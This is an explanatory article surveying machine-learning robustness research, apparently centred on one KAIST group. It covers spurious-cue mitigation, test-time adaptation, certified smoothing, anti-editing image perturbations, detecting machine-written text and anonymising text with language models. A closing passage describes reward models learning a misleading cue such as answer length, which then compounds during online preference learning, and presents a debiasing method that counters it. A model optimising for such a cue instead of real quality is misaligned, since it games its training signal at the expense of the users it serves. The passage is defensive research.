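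*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) warns that badly tuned methods of this type can produce less fair models than ordinary training. Tuning also matters when cue labels are available for training. In *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), Group DRO was among the methods whose accuracy on blond men varied most with the mix of examples used for tuning. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) introduces a score, the "Price of Unawareness", that measures how much worse methods do when tuned without group labels.

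One way to tune without cue labels is to use the predictions of a deliberately biased classifier instead, as *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) does. It groups the validation examples by correct answer and biased prediction, then averages accuracy over the groups. If the biased classifier predicts "car" for a boat, that example would count as conflicting. This resembles LfF, and would presumably also fail to distinguish conflicting examples from mislabelled ones.

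Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that an even simpler rule worked surprisingly well: choose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, ignoring the cue. They tested 20 methods, including LfF, on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. But their rule would hardly help with the boats and cars, because a classifier that relies on water scores 99% on both classes. They also found that the methods improved robustness to some kinds of shift in the make-up of the data but not others, and that improving worst-group accuracy could reduce precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right.

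### From hidden cues to named ones

LfF needs some cue labels for tuning, so a later method from Shin's group, Spread Spurious Attribute, also uses them for training. It trains a network on a small labelled set to predict the cue, and adds the network's confident predictions on unlabelled images to the training data. Once every image has a predicted cue label, Group DRO uses these labels to train the final classifier.

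The network's predictions become confident for common groups first, so with a single confidence threshold, blond men made up only 0.68% of the CelebA images used to train the cue predictor, less than their actual share of 0.83%. Nam, Kim and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each group so that all groups contribute about equally, which raised the share of blond men to 29.5%. With cue labels for only 993 images, 8 of them of blond men, the final classifier reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. Just Train Twice had reached 81.1% with labels for the whole validation set, which is 20 times as large.

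This still requires someone to know what the cue is. Bias-to-Text, a method by Kim and colleagues, aims to identify it. A captioning model describes the images that a classifier gets wrong, and a program extracts the most common keywords. CLIP then scores how much better each keyword fits those images than the correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored about zero, since birds appear in all the photos. On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" showed that a classifier tended to mistake ants on flowers for bees.

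The keywords can also replace cue labels in training. CLIP assigned each training image to the nearest keyword group. Group DRO trained with these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 90.0% with human-made cue labels. However, the cues in both datasets are easy to name in ordinary English. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning models may be uninformative about medical or satellite images, and they leave people to decide whether a keyword describes a real bias.

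*StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) deals with a related problem in CLIP itself. CLIP copes well with many kinds of distribution shift, but training it further on a particular task can make it less robust. StarFT uses a language model to list things that might mislead an image classifier, such as backgrounds, and adds them to the captions used in training. For example, "a photo of a dog" might become "a photo of a dog in the mountains". It then penalises the new model for matching images with these altered captions differently from the original CLIP. The penalty covers only captions that name the wrong class, so the model can still learn the right one.

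After fine-tuning on ImageNet, StarFT reached a worst-group accuracy of 40.2% on Waterbirds, which it had not trained on, compared with 25.9% for the original CLIP and 27.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. This is a clear improvement, but it is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two types of bird.

It is less clear that the improvement comes from naming the misleading features. On four altered versions of ImageNet, accuracy averaged 60.6% without the penalty. It rose to 63.8% when the researchers added random words to the captions, and to 64.2% when they added the words for misleading features. Most of the gain on these tests therefore came from keeping the model close to the original CLIP. The researchers did not report the same comparison for Waterbirds.

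### Adapting after deployment

All these methods prepare a model before anyone uses it. *Test-time adaptation* instead adjusts a model while it is in use, usually without correct answers to learn from. Shin co-authored two papers on this, both with Sung-Ju Lee of KAIST as last author.

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the network's internal numbers using averages and variances from the training data. Fog changes those numbers, so a common form of adaptation recalculates the averages from the latest batch of photos. This works if the batch is a random mixture, but a car's camera on a motorway may record almost nothing but other cars for several minutes. Recalculating the averages can then remove the information that identifies a car.

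In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured how serious this is on CIFAR10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 types of image damage. The error rate was 42.3% without adaptation. Recalculating the averages reduced it to 21.6% when the photos came in random order, but increased it to 73.4% when photos of the same class tended to come together.

Their method, NOTE, makes two changes. The first applies to each photo separately. NOTE compares the photo's own averages with those from training and adjusts the training averages only by the part of the difference that is too large to be chance. If the training average is 10 and the permitted difference is 2, NOTE uses 10 for a photo whose average is 11, and 13 for a photo whose average is 15. It treats the variance in the same way.

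The second change is a memory of 64 recent photos, which NOTE keeps balanced by predicted class. When the memory is full, a new photo from a less common class replaces one from the most common class. NOTE updates the normalisation layers from this memory instead of the latest batch, and adjusts them to make the network's predictions more confident.

When photos of the same class arrived together, NOTE's error rate on CIFAR10-C was 21.1%, compared with 36.2% for the best earlier method. The first change alone reduced the error to 24.6%, so most of the benefit doesn't require any learning during use. NOTE also reduced errors on real motion-sensor sequences, from 62.6% to 51.0% in one dataset. On driving scenes with simulated rain, the error fell from 12.3% to 10.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

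NOTE has to be built into the network before training, and it relies on batch normalisation, which standard transformers don't have. Gong and colleagues also point out that a model that learns from whatever it receives is exposed to biased data and deliberate attacks.

A model adapting without correct answers can also reinforce its own mistakes. In *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a person to mark the model's answers as right or wrong for 3 photos in every batch of 64, without having to give the correct answer. Their method, BiTTA, chooses the photos on which the model's confidence is lowest. It estimates confidence by running the network several times with random parts switched off and averaging the results.

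BiTTA makes an answer more likely if the person approves it and less likely if the person rejects it. For the other photos, BiTTA reinforces the network's normal answer if it matches the answer from the averaged runs, and ignores the photo if it doesn't.

In a test where the type of image damage kept changing, BiTTA reached 87.20% accuracy on CIFAR10-C, compared with 57.23% without adaptation. Human feedback alone gave 58.90% and agreement alone gave 82.64%, so the feedback works mainly by correcting what the model learns by itself. The feedback came from the datasets' correct labels, and in most experiments it was assumed to contain no mistakes.

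Lee and colleagues report that BiTTA beat other methods by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but that average includes some methods that failed badly. On CIFAR-100 photos with the same types of damage, one competitor's final accuracy was 2.24%. BiTTA beat the best competitor given the same feedback by 3.4 points on CIFAR10-C, 1.8 on the CIFAR-100 version and 1.0 on a set of small ImageNet photos. It led by 11 points when the images changed from photos to art, then cartoons, then sketches.

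## Later work on image generators and language models

Test-time adaptation adjusts a classifier to handle damaged photos. The alternative is to repair the photo and leave the classifier unchanged. Diffusion models are suited to this because they learn to remove noise, and in 2023 Shin's group used one to protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations. The group's later papers address problems that generators create, such as fake photos, machine-written text that passes as human, and language models that can work out private facts about a text's author.

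### Guarantees from noisy copies

The guarantees in Jongheon Jeong's papers come from *randomized smoothing*, the majority vote over many noisy copies of a photo. The noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$, which the designer chooses. If the classifier gives the winning answer on a share $p$ of the noisy copies, no perturbation smaller than the *certified radius* can change the result:

$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

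Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 99% becomes 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 1.16.

To compare a perturbation with the radius, one squares the change to every pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adds the squares and takes the square root. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly over them could alter each by about 0.02, or 5 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. On a 224-by-224-pixel photo, the same radius allows less than one step per value.

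Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. If all 10,000 copies agree, the usual bound is about 99.93%, which limits the radius to roughly $3.2\sigma$. A larger radius requires more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tried to ease this trade-off by penalising a network during training when its predictions for noisy copies of the same photo differ from their average. A network that gives the same answer for every copy has a $p$ of 100%, and the ordinary training loss teaches it to give the right answer. Two noisy copies per photo were enough. Added to the strongest training method of the time, the penalty raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 only from 0.785 to 0.799. The penalty's simplicity was the bigger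 advantage, and one of their models was more robust than those from competing methods while taking 2.7 times less time to train. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) still uses their objective for fine-tuning.

### A cascade of noise levels

Other researchers had already found that a diffusion model can clean each noisy copy of a photo before an ordinary classifier labels it, so the classifier needs no special training. But heavy noise destroys details that no denoiser can recover, and the method has to use the same noise level for every photo.

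In *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Jeong and Shin (2023) let the noise level depend on the photo. Their program starts with the heaviest noise, for example $\sigma = 1.0$, and returns an answer if it wins more than half the votes. Otherwise it uses $\sigma = 0.5$, then $0.25$, and returns no answer if there is still no majority.

Earlier schemes that chose a noise level for each photo turned out to give invalid guarantees. The difficulty is that a perturbation can change which noise level the program uses. Suppose that at $\sigma = 1.0$ "boat" gets 45% of the votes, "plane" 30% and "car" 25%, so the program moves on to $\sigma = 0.5$, where "boat" gets 99%. The formula gives a radius of 1.16 for that second vote. But an attacker might instead push "plane" above 50% in the first vote, and the program would then stop there with the wrong answer. Jeong and Shin prove that the guarantee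 holds if one takes the smaller of two limits:

$$R = \min\left\{\sigma_k \Phi^{-1}(p),\; \min_{j}\, \sigma_j \Phi^{-1}(1-q_j)\right\}$$

Here $k$ is the level where the program stopped, $j$ runs over the noisier levels it passed through, and $q_j$ is the largest share any rival answer got at level $j$. In the example, the second limit is $1.0 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.7)$, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.52.

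They also retrained the diffusion model, because it sometimes turns a noisy photo into a clear picture of the wrong thing. They suspect it relies on misleading cues such as backgrounds, much like the classifiers that Learning from Failure tries to correct. When two noisy copies of a photo lead to the same wrong answer, their *anti-consistency loss* pushes the two predictions apart. The vote should then produce no majority, so the cascade moves on to lighter noise. A second loss makes correct answers more consistent, which enlarges the radius.

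The table shows the share of ImageNet photos that each version classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius. Both cascades use the retrained diffusion model.

| Noise levels | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | none | none |
| 0.5 only | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | none |
| 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 12.6% |
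| Cascade from 0.5 to 0.25 | 76.6% | 54.6% | 39.8% | none |
| Cascade from 1.0 to 0.25 | 72.5% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 14.1% |

The paper's headline result is the increase from 30.6% to 72.5%, which compares the longer cascade with the weakest single level. That cascade does worse than $\sigma = 0.5$ alone at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, so it mainly suits someone who needs a few guarantees at large radii. The shorter cascade is a clearer improvement because it does better than $\sigma = 0.5$ in every column where either can give a guarantee.

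Retraining didn't fully solve the problem of confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the cascade starting at $\sigma = 1.0$ cut errors without a clear majority from 43.8% of photos to 5.0%, but errors with a majority rose from 7.6% to 14.5%. The anti-consistency loss reduced errors with a majority to 11.4%, but they were 16.8% with both losses, the setup used for the main results.

The smoothed classifier can also help with ordinary image damage. Jeong and Shin combined a two-level cascade with the unsmoothed classifier and measured 95.0% accuracy, without a guarantee, on the damaged photos of CIFAR10-C, compared with 93.4% for the unsmoothed classifier alone.

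They stress that the method needs a lot of computation. Each vote can take 10,000 runs of a large diffusion model and a classifier, and a photo may need three votes. Using 100 copies per vote takes far less computation, but limits the radius to about $1.5\sigma$. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) point out that the repair step also introduces a distribution shift, because the diffusion model misestimates the noise and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Even so, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which trains a separate network to choose the noise level, treats the 2023 cascade as the state of the art among methods that adapt to each photo.

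### Protecting photos from editing

An *inpainting* model keeps one part of a photo and draws the rest from a text description. Someone could, for example, keep a celebrity's face and generate a picture of them being arrested. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defends against this with adversarial perturbations, faint changes that the owner makes to the photo before publishing it so that later edits come out badly.

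DiffusionGuard relies on a peculiarity of inpainting models. An ordinary diffusion model starts with rough outlines and adds detail later. Choi and colleagues noticed that an inpainting model already draws a detailed face in its first step, probably because its training encouraged it to copy the part it has to keep. They therefore aim the perturbation at that step, in which the model predicts the noise it should remove. DiffusionGuard searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes this prediction as large as possible:

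$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta} \; \mathbb{E}_{M} \, \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_T, M, x+\delta) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the photo, $x_T$ is the random noise from which the model starts, $M$ is the region to keep and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The limit $\eta$ on the change to any pixel value was 16 of 255 steps in the main tests. The owner can't know which outline an editor will draw around the face, so DiffusionGuard varies the outline at random while searching for a perturbation that works for all the variations.

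To test it, the researchers collected 42 images, 32 of them celebrity portraits. They combined each image with five regions to keep and ten editing instructions, for a total of 2,100 edits. One of the metrics, CLIP directional similarity, measures how closely the change in the image follows the change in the text. Lower scores mean the edit failed more badly.

| Defence | Region used to make the perturbation | Four other regions |
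|---|---|---|
| None | 24.40 | 24.29 |
| PhotoGuard | 21.17 | 23.30 |
| DiffusionGuard | 18.95 | 21.84 |

DiffusionGuard does better than PhotoGuard, an earlier defence against inpainting, in both columns. It took 11 seconds to disrupt edits about as much as PhotoGuard did in 90. But less than half of its effect carries over to new regions, even with the varied outlines. In a human survey, its win rate was about 17 percentage points higher than PhotoGuard's. The raters chose the better of two edits, so the survey doesn't show how many edits would still have fooled anyone.

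The evidence that the protection lasts is weaker. Choi and colleagues describe DiffusionGuard as resilient, and it outperformed the other defences in most of their tests with processed images. But after the most damaging ordinary image processing they tried, its score for the original region rose from 18.95 to 23.51, close to the 24.40 of an unprotected photo. Results on a second inpainting model, which the perturbation was not designed for, were also less clear than the example pictures suggest. On new regions, DiffusionGuard scored 23.21 and PhotoGuard 23.66, while another defence did slightly better than both, with 22.88.

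Jongheon Jeong, a co-author of DiffusionGuard, later worked on this weakness at Korea University. In *BlurGuard*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) argue that a protective perturbation must be hard to remove as well as hard to see. Most perturbations are mostly fine speckle, which looks faint to a person but differs statistically from a natural photo. BlurGuard softens the perturbation by a different amount in each part of the image to keep the overall balance of fine and coarse detail natural. By one measure, it kept up to 93% of its effect after every removal method tested, compared with 48% for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

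The owner also has to choose the perturbation before publishing the photo and can't update copies that other people have saved, whereas anyone who wants to edit one can wait for new tools. A better perturbation can't easily remove this imbalance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that determined people may get around the protection, and call for ethical guidelines and laws as well. They say closed models such as DALL-E 3 need further study. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of protective perturbations, cites newer defences for video generators and transformer-based diffusion models.

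### Recognising machine-written text

Developers commonly train a language model to predict text and then train it further to give answers that people prefer, often using scores from a reward model. If this second stage pushes the model towards text with high reward scores, the model's text should score higher than human writing. In *ReMoDetect* (2024), Hyunseok Lee, Tack and Shin therefore use a reward model to detect machine-written text, and they train it further for this purpose.

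ReMoDetect detected text from GPT-4 with an AUROC of 96.1% for biomedical writing, 98.8% for news and 98.7% for stories. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, scored 85.0%, 90.7% and 96.1%. ReMoDetect's advantage was smaller on text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, where both methods scored above 99% for news and stories.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false accusations. If the scores for human and machine text both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with an AUROC of 99% can catch 95% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging 5% of human ones. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written. The detector will flag about 48 of the machine-written essays and about 48 of the 950 human ones, so half the accusations will be wrong.

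The choice of reward model also affects performance. A version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had an AUROC of 100.0% in detecting GPT-4's news writing but 92.1% on biomedical text, four points below the version based on the much smaller DeBERTa. The researchers suggest combining several detectors.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current models. If the argument is right, detection should keep working as long as developers train models towards similar preferences. It could fail if they train a model to write more like a particular person, or if the reward model's scores no longer match what developers reward. People who naturally write in a style that reward models score highly might also face more false alarms.

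### Removing private information

Deleting names and addresses from a text doesn't necessarily hide who wrote it. A person who mentions cycling past Gyeongbokgung Palace to a first job after university has probably revealed that they live in Seoul and are in their twenties. A language model can quickly make such inferences for thousands of texts.

Kyuyoung Kim, Hyunjun Jeon and Shin address this in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025). They build on an existing procedure in which one large model tries to infer private attributes such as age, gender and location, and another rewrites the text to prevent the correct inferences. The cyclist's sentence might become "I cycle past some old walls on my way to work". The first model then tries again on the new text. A third model checks how much of the original meaning survives.

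The researchers record these exchanges, including the reasons and confidence behind each correct guess, and use them to train a small language model. It learns to rewrite text, infer attributes and judge whether the meaning survives, so it can check and improve its own work. A small model can also run on the user's computer, so the user doesn't have to send private text to an outside company for anonymisation. But self-checking misses anything the small model can't infer, and a stronger model might still infer it.

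What counts as private also depends on the situation. A hospital may want to hide patients' conditions but keep its staff's names, while a company may want the reverse. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests whether language models can follow such rules. It has 514 human-written texts from individual, corporate and government sources, and 187 security policies. The researchers divided the texts into 8,053 propositions, about 16 per text, each a single piece of information that a reader could infer.

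For example, an email might say that a clinical trial in Daejeon will move to March because two patients had bad reactions, when the policy forbids revealing patients' health. A good redaction hides the reactions but leaves the place and the new date. A model that deletes the entire email gets a perfect score for security but zero for usefulness. Scoring by propositions detects both leaks and excessive deletion, including leaks where a model removes the forbidden words but leaves enough context to guess them.

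Jeon and colleagues found that more advanced models were better at removing forbidden information but still had trouble preserving the rest. *RedactionBench* (2026), a separate benchmark from June, compared 35 models, including Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT models with access to tools, on 200 documents and similarly concluded that context-dependent redaction remained unsolved. It also found that people differ considerably in what they consider private, so some of the models' apparent errors may be matters of opinion. RedacBench reduces this problem by giving the model a written policy, though someone still has to decide what the policy covers.

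### Bias in preference data

A reward model can also learn a misleading cue. If people often prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, the model may learn to reward length itself, much as a classifier may learn to recognise water instead of boats. The risk grows in *online preference learning*, where a language model writes new answers, a judge picks the better ones and the model trains on those choices before writing the next batch. A slight preference for long answers in one round produces longer answers to choose from in the next. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, a 2025 paper by Dongyoung Kim, Jinsung Yoon and colleagues that KAIST lists, describes a way to preserve the range of qualities people valued in the original comparisons, so that one of them doesn't crowd out the others as training continues.
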